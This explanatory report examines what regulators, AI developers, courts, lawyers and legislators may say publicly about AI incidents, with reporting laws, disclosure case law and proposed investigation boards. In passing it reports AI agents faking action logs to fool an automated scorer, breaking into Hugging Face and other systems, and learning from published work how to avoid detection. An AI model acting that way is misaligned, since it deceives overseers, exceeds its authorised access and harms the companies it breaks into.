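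The Grok images prompted Ofcom's best-known announcement. The regulator contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation and announced it the same day. It called the reports "deeply concerning" but said it would gather evidence before deciding, and that X could respond to any provisional decision before Ofcom made a final one. When X restricted Grok a few days later, Ofcom welcomed the change and said the investigation would continue.

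Ofcom has faced less resistance than the FCA, probably because of the kind of case it handles. The evidence that prompts its investigations is often already public online, so an announcement reveals little new damaging information. Users of a social network are also unlikely to react like a bank's customers, who might rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure they feared.

Once a regulator announces an investigation, the public expects it to finish on a timetable, even if the regulator hasn't set one. The government pressed Ofcom to finish the X case quickly, and Ofcom had to explain that it must follow a legal process that can take months. In February 2026 Ofcom also clarified that its case covered X but not xAI's separate Grok app, because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. People who had heard only that Ofcom was "investigating Grok" could have assumed that the app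 was included.

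## What rules bind a developer's own statements?

A developer is usually freer to talk about an investigation than the agency running it, and is rarely required to tell the public anything. AI laws require it to report the worst incidents to governments, mostly in confidence. Older consumer protection and securities laws forbid it to make misleading statements. Within those limits the company decides what to say, and its lawyers usually advise it to say little.

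### Reporting to governments

Three sets of rules apply to the developers of the largest AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*, requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

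The table draws on the two American laws and on the code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Article 55 and the code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same | A serious incident to which the developer's model led, or probably led |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
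| If someone may soon die or be badly hurt | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, and national authorities where relevant |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
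| Public access to the report | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from freedom-of-information law | Confidential under Article 78 |
| Public summary | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2027 | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2028 | None required |

California and New York define a critical safety incident narrowly. It has to be one of these:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
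- A catastrophic risk becomes real, on a scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach fits none of the first three, since nobody was hurt and nobody has claimed damage near $1 billion. It might fit the fourth, because METR found that some agents had faked entries in the record of their actions to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could disagree about whether the scorer counted as monitoring and whether the faking made a catastrophe more likely. So OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that California did not require it to report the breach. Outsiders can't check whether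 it filed a report, because the reports are not public records.

The European code covers more, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. Its five-day deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, so its deadline would be 25 July.

New York's reporting period can start earlier than California's. It starts once a developer knows enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if no one there has reached that conclusion. This could matter at a company like OpenAI, where staff noticed some of the agents' behaviour weeks before managers understood it. The New York office could argue that the company already knew enough at that point, while the company could tell California that it had not yet discovered an incident.

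In the first report, both states ask for only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally, not the cause. Under the code, the report should include more, such as who was harmed, the chain of events and the developer's response, but the root-cause analysis can wait for a later report. Developers must note any details they don't yet have. The European Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

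### What reaches the public

The confidentiality rules restrict officials and prevent journalists from forcing the release of a report, but they don't stop a developer from publishing the same facts. The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that reports might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This risk is a good reason to withhold the details of an unrepaired software flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that an incident happened.

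The yearly summaries will not help people at risk much. If a model deceived its developer in January 2027, the public might first read about it in 2028, in a report that combines it with other incidents and leaves out the company's name. Legislators could use such a report to spot trends, but it would not help a hospital decide whether to keep using the model.

Employees who want to disclose what a developer hasn't have only limited protection. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they take serious concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention reporters.

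Developers do have to publish a safety framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risks and respond to critical incidents. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty in either state. This makes voluntary promises in the framework legally enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, if a company's framework said that it would tell the public about an escape within a week, the attorney general could sue if it didn't.

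The state penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In New York the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* does not give anyone else a right to sue. Both states penalise only large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so California can collect at most $1 million for one unreported incident, which is under 0.2% of any such company's revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of yearly sales, which is a much stronger threat.

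### False and misleading statements

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. New York's law has the same ban. Both laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A statement has to pass both parts of that test. Suppose a developer's spokesperson tells reporters that no model has ever evaded the company's monitoring, while the security team has a file describing two that did. If she never asked the security team, she spoke in good faith, but a court might well decide that not asking was unreasonable. If the security team had searched properly and found nothing, the statement would probably be safe even if a case turned up a month later.

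A comment under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all, though the commenter admits to not knowing how courts would handle it. The worry is reasonable, because the law doesn't require companies to make accurate statements in place of the misleading ones it punishes. But it exempts honest estimates, and developers already faced larger penalties under older laws for misleading people.

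One rule is the FTC Act, under which the FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. State laws are similar, and California claims, among other things, that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing.

An early statement can also become misleading if the company learns more and doesn't correct it. In July 2020 Blackbaud, which sells software to charities and schools, announced that hackers had not reached donors' bank details or Social Security numbers. Within days its technical staff learned that this was wrong, but they didn't tell the executives responsible for public disclosures, and Blackbaud's August quarterly report left out what the staff had learned. The SEC fined the company $3 million in 2023, and the FTC brought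 its own case the next year. The July statement could have been an honest mistake, and most of Blackbaud's legal trouble came from not correcting it.

### Rules for companies with shareholders

American securities law forbids anyone selling or trading shares from making an untrue statement of an important fact, or from leaving out a fact when the omission would make their statements misleading. This applies to private companies too, whenever they sell shares.

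The Supreme Court has distinguished this kind of half-truth from silence. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it noted that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally amounts to silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), it held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule. A developer that says "no comment" about an incident is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that describes only the harmless part.

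Listed companies have one duty to the public that resembles incident reporting. Under a 2023 SEC rule, they must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. They can leave out technical details that would hamper their response, and the US attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety. But the rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data, so if a listed developer's agents broke into another company, the victim might have to file a notice while the developer did not.

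A company preparing to list has to be more careful, because it is liable for false statements in its registration document even if it made them innocently, and it may not promote its shares outside the official process. In 2004 Google added a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its filing because the magazine had published it shortly before the share sale. These rules still allow ordinary factual announcements, so a listing company can warn customers about a fault, though its lawyers will probably want to read the warning first. Anthropic was preparing to list in October 2026, when the FTC demanded testimony from its executives.

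### Why lawyers advise silence

Anything a company says can be used against it in court as an admission. American courts normally don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. What the company said about the need for those repairs is harder to exclude. California protects expressions of sympathy to accident victims and their families, but not statements of fault made with them. A plaintiff would want to quote OpenAI's post on the Hugging Face breach, which said that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response.

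The European code tries to reduce this fear for reports to regulators. Its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The doubt is sensible, because the Commission can still use the facts in a report to build a case, and the code doesn't bind American courts.

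Lawyers also want to protect legal privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and much of the work they do to prepare for a lawsuit. A company that reveals the substance of that work to outsiders may lose the protection. Most American courts will not let a company show privileged findings to a regulator and then withhold them from plaintiffs.

After a hacker stole data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers arranged for the security firm Mandiant to write a report on the breach. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing. The judge found that Capital One would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit, and that it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

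Cases like this make companies wary of putting findings in writing, which makes it harder for others to learn from an incident. But privilege covers communications and legal work, not the underlying facts. A company can publish when an agent broke in without publishing its lawyers' opinions. OpenAI had CrowdStrike assist its outside lawyers and still published a long technical report.

An early explanation may conflict with what investigators find later, as Microsoft's account of the stolen key did. Opponents can then present the mistake as a lie.

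All of this is sound advice about lawsuits, but it leaves out the people who could have protected themselves if the company had spoken, unless they can sue too. In many American states they can, because a manufacturer that learns of a serious danger after selling a product may have a duty to warn buyers. Courts are still deciding whether AI software counts as a product for this purpose.

### "We cannot comment on an ongoing investigation"

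This sentence suggests that a law forbids the company to speak. Sometimes one does, or a contract does:

- A company that has signed a party agreement with the NTSB must leave public comment to the board.
- A judge may order the people in a case not to discuss it.
- Some secret demands for customer data, mostly in national security and criminal cases, come with an order not to reveal them.
- Liability insurance policies often forbid the customer to admit fault without the insurer's consent.
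- A confidentiality agreement with a business partner may cover the facts of an incident.

Outside situations like these, a company can normally choose whether to speak. It may reveal that the FTC has sent it a demand. The secrecy rule for federal grand juries binds jurors and prosecutors but generally not witnesses, so a company that receives a grand jury subpoena can usually say so. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to keep quiet about its own incident. In the EU, the European Commission's page on confidentiality refers to information that people obtain while carrying out tasks under the AI Act, which would not include a developer's own logs.

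Choosing silence can be reasonable, since a company may not know the answer or may want to avoid influencing witnesses. In that case, "we have decided not to comment yet" would be more accurate than saying it cannot comment, and would let reporters ask why. In January 2024, when the Justice Department was investigating General Motors and its robotaxi company, Cruise, a GM spokesman would say only that the company was cooperating, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise had already shown the risk of saying more but leaving out the most important part.

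### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Cruise later explained, when it published its lawyers' findings, that the car's software had then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

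Cruise said that night that another driver had thrown the woman in front of its car, which had braked hard to reduce the impact. This was true but incomplete. Early the next morning, staff obtained the full video and saw that the car had dragged her. Cruise did not correct its account and kept showing reporters a clip that ended before the car moved again.

Cruise gave regulators much the same account. Its staff already knew about the dragging when they met regulators on 3 October, and they relied on the video to convey it. The internet connection kept failing. "Cruise employees remained silent" when the picture froze, according to the lawyers' report, which Gizmodo quotes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) complained that it had seen only part of the crash and had learned of the dragging from another agency, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the report.

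Cruise had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents, according to Rogerson's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (2024). Its report, which Cruise released in January 2024, criticised the company for continuing "to share incomplete facts and video about the accident", as quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, among other causes. They did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

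The authorities imposed these sanctions:

| Date | Authority | Sanction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | The cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding the full facts from the commission |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, with extra reporting duties | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
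| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000, with prosecution deferred on conditions | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

In the November agreement, Cruise admitted that it had submitted the false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. This is a harsher account than the one its own lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, had given ten months earlier. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because Quinn Emanuel had looked at Cruise's dealings with regulators as a whole and the agreement concerned one written report. Still, the difference is a reason for caution when reading a review that a company has commissioned.

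Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, but losing its permits hurt the company far more. It stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. The DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been candid, since it also judged the cars unsafe.

Every fine Cruise received was for leaving facts out of its account to a government body. No authority punished it for misleading reporters or for commenting during an investigation. Public silence would not have helped, because NHTSA required a report on a crash like this within a day, regardless of what the company told the press. Cruise would have broken no rule by telling everyone on 3 October that the car had moved another 20 feet with the woman underneath.

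Drivers and pedestrians also needed that fact more than anything else in Cruise's statement. They could do nothing about a hit-and-run driver who had already fled, but Cruise's other cars ran the same software and stayed on the road for three more weeks. In November, Cruise recalled 950 of them to change how they responded to a crash.

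## What may courts, litigants and legislators say?

Once an incident leads to a lawsuit, judges and jurors are the least free to discuss it. Lawyers may talk to reporters within their profession's limits, and their clients can say almost anything unless the judge forbids it. Legislators often comment on the same incidents and face hardly any legal limits.

### Why judges speak through rulings

The Judicial Conference's *Code of Conduct for United States Judges* (2014) covers federal judges below the Supreme Court. Under the code, they should not comment publicly on "the merits of a matter pending or impending in any court", including cases before other judges, until the final appeal is over. They may still explain court procedure, teach law and say what their official duties require. State judges follow similar codes.

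A judge who explains a decision in a ruling has heard both sides, and an appeals court can correct the reasoning, but nobody can appeal against what the judge says in an interview.

The usual sanction is recusal, which means the judge has to leave the case. Judges must recuse themselves whenever someone might reasonably question their impartiality, even if they are not biased.

In 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered that Microsoft be split in two for breaking competition law. During the case he had secretly given interviews to journalists, who held them back until he ruled. He called Bill Gates a "smart-mouthed kid" and likened Microsoft's executives to a gang of drug dealers, according to *Secret Justice Judicial Speech*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The appeals court removed him for appearing biased, though it did not find that he actually was. All seven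 judges agreed to send the question of remedies to another judge, IT World Canada reported.

The court also upheld Jackson's main conclusion, that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. Microsoft asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, and the Supreme Court declined. Microsoft still did better than Volkswagen, which had to show that the leak of its fine had changed the outcome.

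The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that Jackson could have made the same criticisms from the bench. Opinions that judges form from the evidence and express in court rarely disqualify them. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyer she suspected that plenty of people did not want to "put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. The lawyer was there and could respond. If the judge had said it to a reporter instead, Musk would have had good grounds to ask for another judge.

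### What lawyers may say to reporters

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 3.6 applies to any lawyer taking part in a case or in the investigation before it. They may not make a public statement if they know, or should know, that it has a "substantial likelihood of materially prejudicing" the proceeding. Lawyers may always give the public this information:

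- the claim or defence, and usually who is involved
- anything in a public record
- the fact that an investigation is under way
- the date or result of any step in the case
- a request for help in obtaining evidence
- a warning, if there is reason to expect substantial harm to someone

Lawyers can confirm an investigation, repeat facts on the public record and warn people in danger. In its commentary on the rule, the bar association treats opinions about guilt and remarks about a witness's credibility as much riskier. It considers criminal jury trials the most vulnerable to publicity, civil trials less so, and cases that a judge decides alone the least. A lawyer may also reply to damaging publicity that the client's side did not start, but only as far as necessary.

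The Supreme Court examined this standard in *Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada* (1991). Dominic Gentile, a defence lawyer in Las Vegas, held a press conference hours after a grand jury charged his client with stealing drugs and travellers' cheques from a vault. He said that his client was innocent and that a police detective was more likely to be the thief. A jury acquitted the client six months later, and the state bar then reprimanded Gentile.

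The justices formed two different majorities. One held that states may discipline lawyers for remarks substantially likely to cause material prejudice, although the press has much stronger protection. It reasoned that lawyers have access to confidential information and that people take what they say about a case as authoritative. The other threw out the reprimand because Nevada's rule was too vague. Gentile had read the rule beforehand and reasonably thought it allowed him to describe his defence. The bar association later rewrote its model rule to remove the ambiguity.

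Rule 3.8(f) further requires prosecutors in criminal cases to avoid public comments that are likely to increase public condemnation of the accused, unless the comments serve a legitimate law enforcement purpose. Prosecutors must also take reasonable care to stop the police from making such comments.

An attorney general can be a prosecutor and a civil plaintiff at the same time. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 university shooting and later sued OpenAI, according to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. OpenAI denies that its products had any connection to the allegations. If an attorney general in this position charged someone, a remark that had been acceptable in the civil suit could become misconduct under the model rules.

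### When a judge can silence a party

The rules for lawyers do not cover their clients. To restrain a party, a judge must issue a gag order, and anyone who disobeys it can face a fine or jail for contempt of court. Appeals courts are suspicious of these orders because they prohibit speech before it happens. Some allow them only when speech poses a substantial likelihood of prejudice, the standard that applies to lawyers, while others require a serious and imminent threat to a fair trial.

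In 2018 a federal appeals court overturned an order restricting what the parties, lawyers and potential witnesses could say publicly about lawsuits over the smell of North Carolina pig farms. The court held that the trial judge should have considered milder measures, such as asking potential jurors what they had read.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers got both sides to promise restraint without issuing a gag order in the case over Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding as a charity. On 27 April 2026, the day the court chose the jury, Musk posted repeatedly on X that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had stolen the charity. The next day the judge asked him how the court could get things done "without you making things worse outside the courtroom" and threatened a gag order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge excoriates Musk for posting about OpenAI case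 and threatens gag order* (2026). Musk replied that OpenAI's own public statements had prompted his posts. He, Altman and Brockman all promised to post little about the trial.

OpenAI might have struggled to defend a gag order on appeal. The jury's verdict was only advisory, so the judge would make the final decision, and courts generally assume that judges can ignore what they read online. She could also tell jurors to stay off X. The jury rejected Musk's claims after a three-week trial, but NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that other claims between the two sides were still pending.

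### The British rule

Under Britain's Contempt of Court Act 1981, anyone who publishes something, including on social media, commits an offence if it creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to active proceedings, whatever they intended. A criminal case becomes active as early as an arrest, but a civil case becomes active only when the court arranges a hearing. People may publish fair and accurate reports of what happens in open court, and they may discuss matters of public interest if any risk to the case is merely incidental. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

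In December 2010, police investigating the murder of Joanna Yeates in Bristol arrested her landlord, Christopher Jefferies. Newspapers published lurid stories about his character. The police released him without charge, and a jury later convicted another man. The High Court still fined the Daily Mirror £50,000 and The Sun £18,000 because it judged the risk to the course of justice at the time of publication, when Jefferies could still have faced trial.

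The table shows how the two systems would treat the same remark. Suppose police have arrested an engineer at Larkfield, the invented company whose agent deleted patients' appointments, and someone says publicly that she was criminally reckless.

| Speaker | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| A prosecutor in her case | Could face professional discipline | Could face contempt proceedings and professional discipline |
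| Larkfield's chief executive | Free to say it unless a judge has issued a gag order, though she could sue for defamation | Could face contempt proceedings |
| A newspaper or a stranger on X | Almost never punishable as contempt, though she could sue | Could face contempt proceedings |

The Act would give Larkfield itself much less protection. Ofcom is not a court, so comments on one of its investigations cannot be contempt under the Act. A judge sitting alone decides most English civil cases, which makes serious prejudice hard to show.

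The British rule can also leave the public worse informed. After the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, police withheld details about the suspect, partly because of contempt law. People spread a false claim online that he was an asylum seeker, and riots followed. In 2025 a committee of MPs concluded that the lack of official information had allowed misinformation to grow. An American police force could have released more details, but that would have increased publicity before a trial, which affects mock jurors.

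### The suits against OpenAI

On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's accusation that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers, in breach of California's computer crime law. LASST also cites a state law, in effect since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

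LASST's claim that about 700 agents took part matches METR's count. METR did not study whether OpenAI as a company acted "knowingly", and a court would have to decide that.

LASST is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, though it says that, as far as it knows, nobody has hacked LASST itself. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that "somebody" should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't, according to the California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the breach, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. If the judge rejects LASST's argument, the case will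 end without a ruling on what OpenAI knew, and the accusation will stay on the public record.

On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own state court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT harms children and other vulnerable people and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. The complaints also cite cybersecurity incidents involving AI, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who had led the states' August letter to OpenAI, said the company was "hurting kids" and "lying to Iowans". The FTC sent OpenAI its demand for documents the same day and declined to comment further.

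Bird is a lawyer in the case, so Iowa's version of Rule 3.6 applies to her. She can repeat what is in the complaint, including the claim that OpenAI misled people. "Lying" goes further because it implies intent, which states often do not have to prove under consumer protection law. Discipline is still very unlikely, because a civil trial was probably many months away and potential jurors would have time to forget the remark.

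Because the eight suits are separate, no single judge can control the publicity. A judge in Nebraska cannot easily restrain Iowa's attorney general, although potential jurors in both states may hear the same interview.

### How allegations become public

In the United States, a complaint normally becomes public as soon as the plaintiff files it, and the defendant usually has weeks to respond. The lawyer who signs it must first make reasonable inquiries, but may include claims they expect to prove only later with the defendant's documents. Plaintiffs can rarely be sued for defamation over what they allege in a complaint, and journalists have similar protection if they report the complaint fairly. In California, a lawyer can lose protection from defamation suits by repeating the claims to reporters in breach of the trial publicity rule.

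Readers then see headlines such as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The last two words attribute the claim, but a hurried reader may remember only the rest. OpenAI has acknowledged that staff noticed agents misusing a message board and the internet weeks before the breach, but it denies that the leaders handling incidents understood this. "Knew" presents LASST's side of that dispute as fact. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) was more careful about the states' suits and ended by saying that nobody had established the allegations in court.

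Readers can also misunderstand early rulings. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge has to assume that the allegations are true and decide whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Letting the case continue doesn't mean that the evidence supports the plaintiff.

Exhibits carry more weight because they are real documents, but each side chooses which parts to quote, so a genuine extract can still give an incomplete picture. In January 2026, Musk's side quoted Brockman's private notes from 2017 to argue that OpenAI's leaders had misled Musk. OpenAI replied by publishing longer passages and said that Musk had left out the context.

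### What protective orders keep secret

Before a trial, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, a process called discovery. If a company shows good cause, such as the need to protect trade secrets, a judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see this material. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a judge could stop a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained only through discovery in a lawsuit it was part of. The newspaper could still publish the same facts if it learned them another way.

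In an AI case, the states' lawyers might read thousands of an agent's logs and be unable to discuss them. If they found that the agent was still dangerous, they would have to ask the judge for permission to warn people. A Florida law limits this problem by forbidding the state's courts to issue orders that conceal a public hazard. Lawyers could argue over whether a chatbot counts as a hazard, since the law refers to things such as devices and products that have caused injury and are likely to do so again.

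Judges usually need stronger reasons to seal evidence once the parties rely on it in important motions or at trial, so more becomes public at that stage, though the parties choose much of it. Some material still stays private. In a separate competition case, a Texas judge ordered Musk's companies and Apple to show him their settlement privately after OpenAI demanded to see it, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. The judge could then check OpenAI's argument about the terms before deciding who else should see them.

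Two weeks before the trial of Musk's suit, Gonzalez Rogers suddenly closed a hearing without giving a reason, the Daily Journal reported in *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026). She may have had a good reason, such as protecting confidential business information, but stating it in a sentence would have let the press decide whether to object.

### What legislators may say

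The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of the US Congress from being sued or prosecuted for what they say in a debate or a committee hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that the clause does not cover press releases and newsletters. A senator had used both to mock a scientist's publicly funded research on monkeys, and he later settled the scientist's defamation claim.

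Members of Congress now have nearly the same protection from defamation suits outside Congress as inside it. Under a 1988 law, when someone sues a federal employee for harm done in the course of their job, the government usually takes the employee's place, and people cannot sue the government for defamation. In 2020 a federal appeals court applied this to tweets by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Deb Haaland. A developer therefore has little legal recourse if a senator falsely accuses it on X.

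British MPs have the same freedom from lawsuits over what they say in Parliament. But under the House of Commons' sub judice rule, they should not mention a case in debates or questions while it is active in a British court, unless the Speaker allows it. A criminal case becomes active when someone is charged, and a civil case when the court arranges a hearing. The rule does not apply when MPs are making laws. It also does not cover regulators' inquiries, so MPs could discuss Ofcom's investigation of X freely.

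Congress has no comparable rule, and its committees often investigate matters that are before the courts. In November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses, starting in January. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that they would need "to plant new forests" for all their subpoenas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Democrats' plans include oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

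*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what members of Congress say they will investigate. The statements that already draw conclusions are mainly about the chipmaker Nvidia and how its advanced chips reached China. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, promised an inquiry into "business malfeasance by NVIDIA". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, promised to investigate "any wrongdoing", which leaves open whether there was any. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, wanted to question the FBI before calling Nvidia's executives.

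Members of Congress had mostly been more careful about the summer's AI incidents. In August, House Democrats asked what "failures or potential negligence" lay behind the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. In September, Hawley wrote to Altman promising an investigation that would "seek those answers", according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, but he also called the company's leaders reckless that day.

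The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new cross-party group in the House, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly by drawing on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. Lawmakers would get an early explanation, but because a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, much of that explanation might come from the company that built the system.

A committee that announces its conclusion in advance weakens its own report, since readers will wonder whether the evidence could have changed anyone's mind. The announcement does little harm in court, though. Congress may not investigate purely to expose or punish someone, but judges rarely question the motives for an inquiry that could lead to legislation. A company would therefore find it hard to resist a subpoena by quoting a remark like Jeffries'.

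Legislators can do more damage to someone else's case. In 1955, before the FTC's commissioners had decided a merger case against the food company Pillsbury, senators questioned the FTC's chairman about it at length in a hearing and criticised a preliminary ruling. In 1966 a federal appeals court set aside the FTC's final order because the hearing had interfered with the commissioners' role as judges. Similarly, if senators pressed Andrew Ferguson in 2027 to say that OpenAI broke the law, and the FTC then brought the case in its own tribunal, OpenAI could use the senators' questions to challenge the result.

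## What rule would suit AI incidents?

Several bills in Congress would create a body to investigate AI incidents as the NTSB investigates crashes. Their sponsors have explained who would run it and what it could demand, but have said little about what anyone could tell the public before it published its findings. Congress could copy the NTSB's rule, under which a company that takes part in an investigation leaves public comment to the investigators. But AI incidents differ from plane crashes in several ways, and not all of those differences support such a restriction.

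### How AI incidents differ from plane crashes

**The developer holds nearly all the evidence.** Crash investigators hold the wreckage, but an AI agent's logs stay on its developer's servers, where the developer's staff can read them on the first day. Outsiders may be unable to check the developer's explanation for weeks, so there is more reason to restrict what it says about the cause than what an aircraft maker says. But nobody else can supply the basic facts, so a good rule would push the developer to publish those facts sooner.

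**The same model may still be running after an incident.** Other aircraft of the same type also keep flying after a crash, but airlines know which ones they are. A developer may offer one model to thousands of customers, some of whom use it through another company's product without knowing its name. People therefore need a warning quickly. The NTSB requires companies to get approval before writing to customers about an accident, but an AI rule should not require approval for warnings.

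Published details can help attackers, which is a reason to withhold the method of a break-in until someone has fixed the flaw, but not to hide the break-in itself. AI agents can also learn from what investigators publish, just as OpenAI's agents learned about their test from a published paper. If a report explained which alarm caught an agent, later models might learn to avoid that alarm.

Outside evaluators need the developer's consent to do their work. METR had to accept OpenAI's redactions and choice of dates. This is a reason for the law to set evaluators' terms, including what they may publish.

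An AI incident can also go unnoticed, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models did, so people may first learn of it when an investigation is confirmed. Confirming a plane crash investigation tells people little because they already know about the crash.

### What the four proposals include

On 24 September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act (Johnson 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them (SC Media, *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*). The board could issue subpoenas but could not regulate. It would have to publish its findings after each investigation (ExecutiveGov).

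Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. The bill would create an investigative board inside the cybersecurity agency CISA that would not assign civil or criminal liability, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The board would have to publish its criteria for choosing incidents and approve each investigation by majority vote, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

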